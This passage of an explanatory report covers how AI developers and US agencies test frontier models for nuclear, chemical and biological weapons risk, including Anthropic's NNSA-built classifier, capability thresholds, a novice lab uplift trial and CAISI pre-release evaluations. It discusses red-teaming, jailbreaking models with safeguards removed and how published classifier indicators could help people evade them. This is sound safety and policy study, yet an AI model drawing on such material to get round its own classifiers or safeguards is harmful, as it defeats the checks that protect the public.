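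One result from live traffic is encouraging. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the testers had not designed their prompts for this classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent, and professional red-teamers may not write like real attackers.

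### Is the classifier worth having?

Some critics doubt that the classifier has anything to protect. In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, published in WIRED, Gault (2025) asked whether it would work. One sceptic was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety. She considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theatre, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She reasons that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

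Khlaaf is right that a model cannot recite a document it has never seen. But the cases of Phillips and Morland suggest that a capable reader can work out a worrying amount from public sources, and the government went to court over that. Models have also become much better at scientific reasoning since she made the argument, so a document's absence from the training data now offers less protection.

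Her argument is a stronger objection to the red-teaming. If Claude 3 Sonnet contained little information about weapons, a year of failed attempts to extract dangerous answers would be weak evidence that the specialists had asked the right questions. They would need to repeat the red-teaming with each substantially better model.

A classifier can also be useful when the model can't provide dangerous information. It sorts conversations by what the user seems to want, and a person who asks for help with a nuclear weapon is worth noticing even if the chatbot's answer is useless.

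The nuclear experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum gave a different reason to think the threat is slight, which is that terrorists lack material more than knowledge. Zhang and Henderson similarly write that if anyone with a chatbot can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on intervening later, which would presumably include guarding the material. This is a good argument against treating the classifier as a major defence, but a weaker one against having it at all, because a classifier costs far less than guarding plutonium and doesn't replace the guards. The classifier would probably do little about states seeking design knowledge, since a state that can run its own model is unlikely to type its questions into an American company's chatbot.

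A more awkward problem is that outsiders cannot check the classifier, because they have not seen the indicators or the test prompts, and NNSA's findings are secret. If the classifier flags a nuclear engineering student's conversation, the student cannot find out which rule caused it. However, publishing the indicators could help people evade the classifier. Someone with the relevant knowledge did check the labels, and Anthropic published more about its method and its errors than it had to.

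However, NNSA had helped to design the classifier it was checking. A national laboratory that had taken no part could test the classifier on a new set of prompts and publish only the error rates. People without security clearance could measure the false-alarm rate, since harmless questions contain no secrets. If Anthropic let a few university departments submit several thousand ordinary questions from reactor physics, nuclear medicine and arms control, they could report how many the classifier flagged without seeing the indicators it uses.

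NNSA's neutrality is also open to question, because the US government is a customer of Anthropic. Axios noted that Anthropic disclosed the red-teaming one week after launching a partnership to bring Claude to US intelligence agencies. In early 2025, Anthropic joined an event where scientists from several national laboratories tried Claude on their own research problems. Officials who want to use a product may be reluctant to find serious faults in it, but an agency considering giving a model access to its secrets has more reason than most to test it properly.

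This kind of cooperation could also give private companies sensitive national security information. In this case, NNSA seems to have shared only a list it had prepared for sharing, some example prompts and high-level results. The list is still sensitive because it shows what the government looks for, and keeping it safe now depends on Anthropic's security.

Companies already handle more sensitive material under contract. In June 2026, for example, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud computing environment, set up with Amazon Web Services, for information up to the level of Secret Restricted Data. This is a limited precedent, because the project was part of modernising NNSA's own computing rather than a test of AI models, and hosting encrypted files is different from telling a company's engineers what the files contain. NNSA's decision to share indicators rather than the knowledge behind them is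 the better protection.

### Other developers, and the partnership in 2026

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy the method. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and its spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It is unclear whether any has done so.

"Easily" may be optimistic, because although training a classifier is routine work for a large developer, this one depends on NNSA's list and on NNSA staff having time to check hundreds of labels. Anthropic proposed that other developers build similar safeguards in partnership with the agency. Each company would then compete for the same specialists' time, and its classifier would need new tests on its own users' conversations. The method also offers little to developers that publish their weights, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

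The partnership became uncertain in 2026. In February, Anthropic still described it as current and dated the formal agreement to February 2024, two months before the red-teaming began. Then President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. Salem (2026) reported on 6 March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson told her that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology.

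It is not clear how that review ended, or whether the order stopped NNSA from testing Claude. Checking whether a model is dangerous is different from using it, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to check its models. But NNSA staff cannot red-team a model in a classified environment if they have had to remove it.

Anthropic's published safety assessments also changed. In the February system card, its weapons thresholds covered all four CBRN domains, and it relied on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments. The weapons thresholds that Anthropic summarised in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covered only chemical and biological weapons, so any nuclear finding from NNSA would have had no threshold of its own in that summary. This does not prove that the nuclear testing had ended, because Anthropic had never published those results.

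Relations with the government had improved by October 2026, at least commercially. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a three-year, $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for using AI in science, and an expanded agreement to supply Claude to government bodies at a discount. Neither entry concerns nuclear testing.

If NNSA did withdraw, even for a few months, Anthropic had no nuclear evaluations of its own to use instead. It could have kept the classifier running, but the indicators came from red-teaming much older models, and Anthropic would have had nobody cleared to say whether they still covered the right things.

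## Biological risk: deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards

Anthropic leaves nuclear testing to NNSA, but in biology developers do most of the testing themselves and hire specialists to help. Deciding when to strengthen a model's safeguards is difficult, because acting too early gets in the way of people who work on vaccines, and a developer that waits too long may already have helped somebody build a weapon.

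In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted stronger safeguards before they had established that their models were dangerous enough to need them.

### How a capability threshold works

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic set a capability threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. A model that reaches this threshold needs a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The next threshold, for ASL-4, is the ability to substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

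The definition also needs a baseline. Anthropic measured a model's help against the tools available in 2023. If it had compared each model only with the previous one, the help could have grown a little with every release without any single model seeming to add much.

A "rule-out" test can show that a model is below the threshold. It may be as simple as a set of multiple-choice questions, because a model that does badly on basic virology is unlikely to be much use to an attacker. A "rule-in" test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. This is much harder to show and usually requires a trial with human participants.

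Capability tests are imprecise, so for many models a developer can neither show that the model has reached the threshold for stronger safeguards nor rule it out. Under the policy set out in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company must apply the stronger safeguards in these cases. It can go without them only if it has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

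The ASL-3 safeguards include classifiers that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow range of CBRN information in real time. Anthropic designed them to prevent extended help with a weapon, not to stop users from finding a single well-known fact. The safeguards also include more than 100 security controls, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights.

### Claude Opus 4: too close to rule out

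The biology results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4 did not all point the same way:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to acquire a bioweapon, with or without the model | Uplift of up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% |
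| 33 questions about bioweapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25%, and the group with it averaged 63%.

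The uplift was below 2.8×, so Claude Opus 4 had technically passed. But if the first group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9×. In such a small group, a single much weaker plan could have lowered the average that much.

The scoring also limited how much uplift the trial could show. Because the first group scored 25%, even perfect plans from everyone who used Claude would have produced an uplift of only 4×, below the 5× threshold. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two scores, the trial could not have reached it either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could have reassured Anthropic or left it in doubt, but it was badly suited to showing that a model was dangerous.

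On the first virology task, Claude Opus 4 scored above the cutoff for ruling in the danger. On the bioweapons questions it did slightly worse than an older Claude model, although Anthropic considered that test unreliable because the grading varied. Every participant in the planning trial also made at least one critical error. Anthropic concluded that it could rule out ASL-4 but not ASL-3, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

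This precaution was easier because Anthropic had prepared for it. The company had begun work on the safeguards when its best model did not yet need them, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Without that work, it would have had to choose between delaying the release and accepting a risk it could not measure.

Outside specialists helped assess the model before its release. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned it for three days, with and without its safeguards, and reported a substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon. Two specialist firms, SecureBio and Signature Science, helped develop the virology tasks. The British and American government institutes ran their own tests, and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself,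 so it drew on the institutes' analysis of chemical risks.

None of these outsiders could block the release. One internal team wrote the report on the model's capabilities, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. But the outsiders probably had more influence than their formal position suggests. Anthropic had to rule the danger out, so one credible specialist with an unresolved worry could be enough to bring in stronger safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger, that specialist would have had to provide it.

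### ChatGPT agent and the "High" rating

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but would treat it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) noted that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product to get the rating.

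OpenAI's main argument was that enough improvements would eventually take a model over the threshold, even if each looked minor by itself. Its previous models had already come close, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better.

OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific to write questions about tacit knowledge, choosing the firm for its experience with dangerous biological agents in a national security setting. All the models OpenAI tested beat the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). Before OpenAI added its safeguards, specialists from Signature Science tested whether the model could help design novel biological threats. They found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

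Eight people from SecureBio also tested a version of the agent without safeguards. On ten hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. But during some other tests, the agent suddenly began answering quickly, without its usual long searches, and its scores fell below o3's. Specialists who don't control the system they are testing can end up measuring a fault like this instead of the agent's ability.

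OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, recommended the High rating and later found the safeguards sufficient. The outside experts had no vote, but they influenced the safeguards. OpenAI's threshold concerned help to novices. While working on descriptions of possible attacks, the experts identified a second danger, that the model might help people who already had expertise to create, modify and use known biological threats. OpenAI added protections against this before the launch, although its definition of High did not require them. Specialists brought in only for the final test would have had less chance to point out that the threshold was too narrow.

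The decision also meant that OpenAI had to show its safeguards worked. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent commentary, observes that for the first time OpenAI's claim to safety rested on its safeguards, and not just on a lack of dangerous abilities. It was therefore important to test the safeguards by attacking them before launch, and CAISI and UK AISI both did this.

OpenAI also ran a small study in which novices with a background in other sciences took two hour-long quizzes on making biological weapons, one with ordinary web resources and one with ChatGPT agent. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, the average was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it.

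These results are less reassuring than they look. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. The participants also used a version of the product with safeguards, so their low scores may reflect those safeguards rather than limits in the model's knowledge.

In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, praised the precautionary rating. OpenAI has kept using it. The company says it again lacked definitive evidence when it gave GPT-5 the same rating, and by the time of GPT-5.5 Instant it had extended the rating to its Instant series.

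### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans and quizzes don't test laboratory work. The best public evidence on how AI affects that work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

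The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The work used a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The trial used models without safety classifiers, including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with ASL-3 safeguards a month earlier. Most participants were undergraduates, similar to the people described in Anthropic's definition of the threshold. The trial was therefore a fairly direct check on Anthropic's precaution, though a late one.

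The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

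The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, which is another reason to treat the estimate cautiously.

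Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group found AI less useful as the weeks went by.

National security specialists had unusual power in this trial. They sat with virologists and biosecurity experts on a board that advised on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. The board was not wholly independent of the AI industry, because the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board.

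### What a null result on older models can show

The trial supports the limited conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. Of the 77 people who had the models, 73 failed to complete the core tasks. The same models had done very well on written biology tests, so a high score is weak evidence that a novice with the model could do the work.

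But finding no significant difference does not show that there was none. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. They gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not test whether AI could help anyone set one up or obtain materials. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to carry out a project from start to finish.

The result is even less informative about the models of 2026. The researchers published it in February 2026, nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4 and in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that waits for a trial like this before strengthening its safeguards will usually get the result after it has replaced the model. The trial is more useful as a baseline. If researchers repeated it with current models and the success rate rose from 5% to 30%, they would have strong evidence of a change.

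Few developers had published any human trial when these decisions began. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with one. Newer studies disagree. Biology showed the least uplift in the Amazon trial, but the trial described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI helped participants substantially on stand-in tasks.

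### Is hands-on skill still the barrier?

Some experts think tacit knowledge remains the main obstacle for a novice. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner must still recognise them under a microscope and keep them free of contamination. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI took a similar view. They thought it could speed up graduate students' work considerably, but that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

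Others think tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than it seems, or that the trials lag too far behind the models to settle the question. When Anthropic surveyed experts for its work on Claude Opus 4, most agreed that tacit knowledge was important, but some said people might overstate it as a barrier. Anthropic said it was unsure how to weigh practical skill against theory.

The laboratory trial does not fully support either view. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices without AI learned to do it, which surprised the researchers. They struggled much more with assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues report that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task, so although people with AI placed their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things.

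This was partly a failure of the models' knowledge and reasoning, which newer models may have corrected. The researchers point to more specialised biology systems that make far fewer errors of this kind. If the models' mistakes held people back more than poor manual skills in the laboratory did, better models could raise the success rate quickly, even if those skills did not improve.

A better model might just move novices on to the next difficult step. In the trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and very few people in either group produced the virus. The trial can't settle whether a better model would help more than that, but it weakens the assumption that the need for practical skill will keep protecting the public as models improve.

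### Known weapons and novel weapons

By 2026, Anthropic no longer had much doubt that its best models could help with known weapons. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of novel weapons.

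Anthropic had also changed how it makes these judgements. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy that puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic judged that this model had probably crossed CB-1. It has since treated several other models as CB-1, including Claude Opus 5 (in its July system card) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (on its transparency page).

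The rating affects how much help users can get. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1, for the public, has safeguards that block some work in biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions, which Anthropic offers to vetted people and organisations. A vaccine researcher who hasn't been vetted may therefore get less help than the model could give.

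CB-2 is much harder to judge. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that the model, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged its new model to be below CB-2 too, "with some uncertainty".

The wording of the threshold had changed shortly before the June decision. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, the earlier description focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new description is harder to meet. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers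 sounds closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

A change like this may be justified, since the earlier wording was too vague to apply. But the company that has to meet the threshold also wrote the new definition. An outside specialist who had agreed to the old wording could have told readers whether the change was only a clarification.

The evidence for these decisions also depends heavily on the people who test the model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, concludes that Anthropic relied mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In those tests the model did not show the strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical advice that the threshold requires. This is reasonable evidence, but testers who do not know how to get the best out of the model, or who have never worked on anything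 like a weapons programme, may underestimate what it can do.

Government specialists have taken part in some of this work. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 list ASL-4 red-teaming with CAISI, whereas a single bioengineering and biosecurity expert tested Claude Opus 4 for ASL-4 risks over two days. For the September model, Anthropic ran most evaluations itself, and wrote that outside evaluators' input contributed to its risk assessment and its decision to launch. Outside evaluators could therefore affect the decision, but Anthropic still made it.

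One proposal is to add warning levels between the thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers should decide in advance what partial evidence would trigger extra measures, leaving less room for motivated reasoning once the results are in. Anthropic already takes some measures before a threshold is reached. It added protections against novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 while judging that they had not reached CB-2. Extra levels would create more boundaries to argue about, but reaching one of them could require a developer to call in government specialists before the decision becomes urgent.

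### What intelligence on real groups adds

A biology test estimates how much a model would help someone who tried to make a weapon, but it cannot measure how many people are trying. If a model raised a group's chance of success from 5% to 7%, it would add two successes for every hundred groups that tried, so the total increase depends on the number of groups. A trial might provide the two success rates, but the number of groups has to come from intelligence or police work.

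Intelligence can also correct a test's assumptions about the attacker. The novices in the laboratory trial worked alone, had the right equipment and had no reason to fear arrest. A real group might include a trained biologist and have years to work, or it might have no laboratory.

University of Cambridge research from July 2026, described in The Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, for combat operations and designing explosive devices. This is evidence that the group is interested in AI and weapons, but not that it is interested in biology. A developer that knew only its own test results could spend all its effort on pathogens while a group like this was asking about something else.

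Intelligence specialists could check some of the assumptions behind the thresholds. CB-2 depends on the claim that rare expertise is what limits the development of novel weapons. A university biologist can judge whether the science is difficult, but someone who has studied secret state programmes is better placed to know whether they lacked experts, money or the will to continue. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that its description of possible attacks depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and plans to revise those assumptions as international tensions change.

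Specialists may have to share only their conclusions, as NNSA did with its nuclear indicators. Even a short conclusion could be useful, such as that a developer is testing the wrong step or underestimating the attacker's patience.

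## Testing before release: the US centre and its agreements with developers

The outside testers of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent included a US government centre, part of NIST, that serves as the main contact for AI companies. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It sees unreleased models because developers have agreed to show them.

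### From two developers to five

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a type of agreement that *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their release. It also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements.

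NNSA had by then been red-teaming Claude for four months, so two parts of the government had arrangements to test the same company's models. In October 2024 the President divided the work among the agencies. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, assigned it as follows:

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
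|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce Department, through the institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan them; Energy provides facilities |
| Cyber | Commerce Department, through the institute | National Security Agency |

This division fits the secrecy rules. NNSA already handles Restricted Data, whereas the Commerce Department would presumably have had to acquire clearances and facilities. Chemistry and biology involve fewer secrets, so the institute can do useful unclassified work there.

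The classified chemical and biological tests were the least developed part of the plan. Biden asked for a roadmap for them within 210 days and, within 270 days, a pilot project to supply facilities. The roadmap had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development. A government laboratory that asks a model how to make a nerve agent and then checks whether the answer is right can appear to be doing research that the weapons treaties forbid.

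Biden left office 88 days after he signed the memorandum. The earliest deadline for any of these tests was 120 days, so the Trump administration inherited all of the work. Although the memorandum cited the executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025, the division of work seems to have continued in practice. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list cyber, chemical and biological risks as the domains of CAISI's national security tests, but not nuclear ones.

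The agencies also needed a way to work together. In November 2024, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members:

- the Defense Department and its National Security Agency
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
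- Homeland Security
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The taskforce's members lend experts and equipment, and they develop tests and carry out red-teaming together. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies.

A list of members does not show who does the testing. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, chose an applied research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI investment as its representatives (PNNL, 2024). Neither job title suggests a background in weapons, but the representatives can presumably consult colleagues who have one.

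In July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended more than 90 federal actions. One was to "build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations", as quoted by NIST. The recommendation gave this task to CAISI but did not require companies to do anything.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, published by Tom's Hardware, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to match the Action Plan. It concluded that every major American developer now took part, although its list of five does not include Meta.

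The White House then finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as concerning hacking, so the framework did not obviously add anything for CBRN risks.

### One evaluation, step by step

An evaluation starts when a developer gives the centre access to a model. The 2024 announcement refers to "major new models" without defining the term, so the developer presumably has a large say in which models count. There is no public capability threshold above which the developer must give the centre access, and no public minimum period between access and release.

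A test's usefulness can depend on when the developer hands over the model. Biden allowed the Energy Department up to 30 days for a first nuclear and radiological evaluation, starting when NNSA received the model at the right classification level. If a developer handed over its model ten days before launch, an evaluation that took the full 30 days would finish 20 days after the release.

The developer also has to choose which version of a model to provide. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If the safeguards are left in place, refusals can hide what information the model could provide.

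Testers need the protected version as well, to find out whether its safeguards hold. A company's terms of service normally forbid users from jailbreaking a model, which means getting around its safeguards. The agreements waive those terms for CAISI's staff.

Evaluators may also change the model themselves. Biden wanted NNSA to test models without significant modifications and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that could improve their performance. A model might do badly on a weapons question only because nobody has trained it on the subject, and someone who stole the weights could do that training.

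Biden's plan for NNSA combined automated tests with human red-teaming. Automated tests are easy to repeat and can quickly show whether a new model is better than the last one. Specialists can then concentrate on the subjects where the new model has improved, and ask follow-up questions that aren't in the fixed tests. NIST says that evaluators from across government "may participate" and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, but it does not promise that a weapons specialist will take part in every test.

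Tests that use secret questions have to be run in a classified environment. Biden told the Energy Department to create the technical and legal means to bring companies' models into its facilities. For chemical and biological tests, Homeland Security would supply information about threats and help interpret the results. A chemist may overestimate or underestimate how useful a model's answer would be to the groups that Homeland Security watches.

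NIST says the May 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" in such environments. That is a stronger claim, because an agreement can allow classified testing that never takes place.

CAISI then shares its results with the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards. Biden had asked the institute to share its results before a model's release, along with any suggestions for reducing the risk. In 2026, NIST described the intended outcome as "voluntary product improvements".

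In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's work with the British institute. This is the best public evidence that the feedback can lead developers to change their products, although NIST did not present the improvements as CBRN findings.

The taskforce also aims to give its findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". An agency that tracks terrorists, for example, could learn from them which kinds of assistance from AI to watch for.

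But an agency might also want to know what the model could do for its own work. Biden had kept these purposes separate by making each agency responsible for evaluating any model it wanted to use for national security. NIST's 2026 announcement makes the separation less clear, because it says the agreements should also help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition.

The developer makes the final decision on release. Specialists can recommend a delay, and a company that ignored them would face hard questions if something went wrong, but the public descriptions of the agreements give no indication that specialists have any authority over the decision.

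### What more than 40 evaluations amount to

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not list the evaluations, so the total does not show how many covered CBRN risks, how many different models CAISI tested, or how often it tested them without safeguards. Nor does it show how often CAISI found problems and whether developers acted on them.

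Forty evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements is an average of two a month. That would have been very fast if each had involved classified work and red-teaming by several agencies, so some were probably short automated tests. The total is a poor measure of scrutiny because it counts a morning of automated questions the same as a month of work by weapons scientists.

CAISI has published little about its CBRN test results. The best-known results are in joint reports with the British institute from late 2024, which included biology tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, much of the public information has come from developers. Anthropic, for example, has mentioned ASL-4 red-teaming with CAISI. This is awkward because the company being tested chooses how much to disclose.

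The centre has been more open about Chinese models. Nextgov/FCW reported that the centre had concluded a DeepSeek model did worse than others in areas such as accuracy, security and cost efficiency, none of which measures CBRN risk. NIST also lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public.

Detailed results could help an attacker, and publishing them would make developers less willing to hand over unprotected models. These are good reasons to keep the details confidential, but they don't justify publishing only a total. For each released model, CAISI could state which domains it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether cleared specialists took part, without revealing any test questions.

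### No power to compel or block

NIST's 2024 and 2026 announcements summarise the agreements without reproducing them, and neither mentions any power to demand a model or to delay or stop its release. Biden's memorandum described the institute's testing as voluntary and made its first tests "subject to private sector cooperation". If an agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the findings and any recommendations to the developer.

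The nuclear domain is a partial exception. Biden asked the Energy Department to recommend any corrective action needed, including steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. That Act allows the government to subpoena a developer or seek an injunction against it. Biden's instructions on chemical and biological tests mentioned no comparable law.

The memorandum provided for some checking inside government. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. At least once a year, the institute had to tell the President what it had found, whether the risks needed reducing, and whether the measures taken had worked. These provisions did not require a public version of the institute's report to the President, or a report to Congress.

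Outsiders have also had difficulty finding out the rules for later testing. In autumn 2026, the Trump administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

One advantage of voluntary testing is that a developer that trusts the testers may give them a model without safeguards and help them draw out its full capabilities, whereas one that is only obeying an order may do the minimum. The arrangement also has support from industry. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right home for this work, which he described as bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis".

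However, the system relies most on a developer's goodwill when a test has gone badly, a launch is close and competitors are about to release their own models. Five developers have signed agreements, but this is weak evidence of how they would behave then, because they gave up much less by signing than they would by cancelling a release.

### How long the government keeps models and results

Neither announcement limits how long the government may keep a model or its test results. Biden's instructions for moving models into Energy Department facilities also gave no date for returning or deleting them. The agreements themselves may include such terms, but there is no public rule.

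A copy of a leading model without its safeguards is worth stealing, and so is a record of the model's most dangerous answers. A developer might protect its own copy carefully and still have the model stolen from a government computer.

Deleting everything would also cause problems, because testers need old results to judge whether a new model is more dangerous, and investigators might want to query the exact model an attacker used. It might make sense to delete the weights after a fixed period and keep the results under tighter protection.

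In other tests, the government may never hold the model, because its staff can send questions to a version on the developer's servers. The developer could then keep those questions, which is a particular concern if the government hopes to reuse them.

### Why chemical risk needs its own tests

In October 2026, the centre's partnership with the company Scale AI produced its first benchmark, DualChem, a standardised chemistry test for AI models. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the government chose the subject.

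Chemical weapons often get less attention than biological ones because chemicals do not reproduce. A commenter on *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a pathogen can spread by itself, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much somebody makes and releases. A model that names a toxic substance therefore provides only a small part of what an attacker needs, and help with production would matter more.

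Concern about AI and chemistry predates today's chatbots. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023) describes an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues in which a deep-learning model generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents and new compounds predicted to be even more toxic. The result was alarming, although a list of molecules with predicted toxicity does not include instructions for making them.

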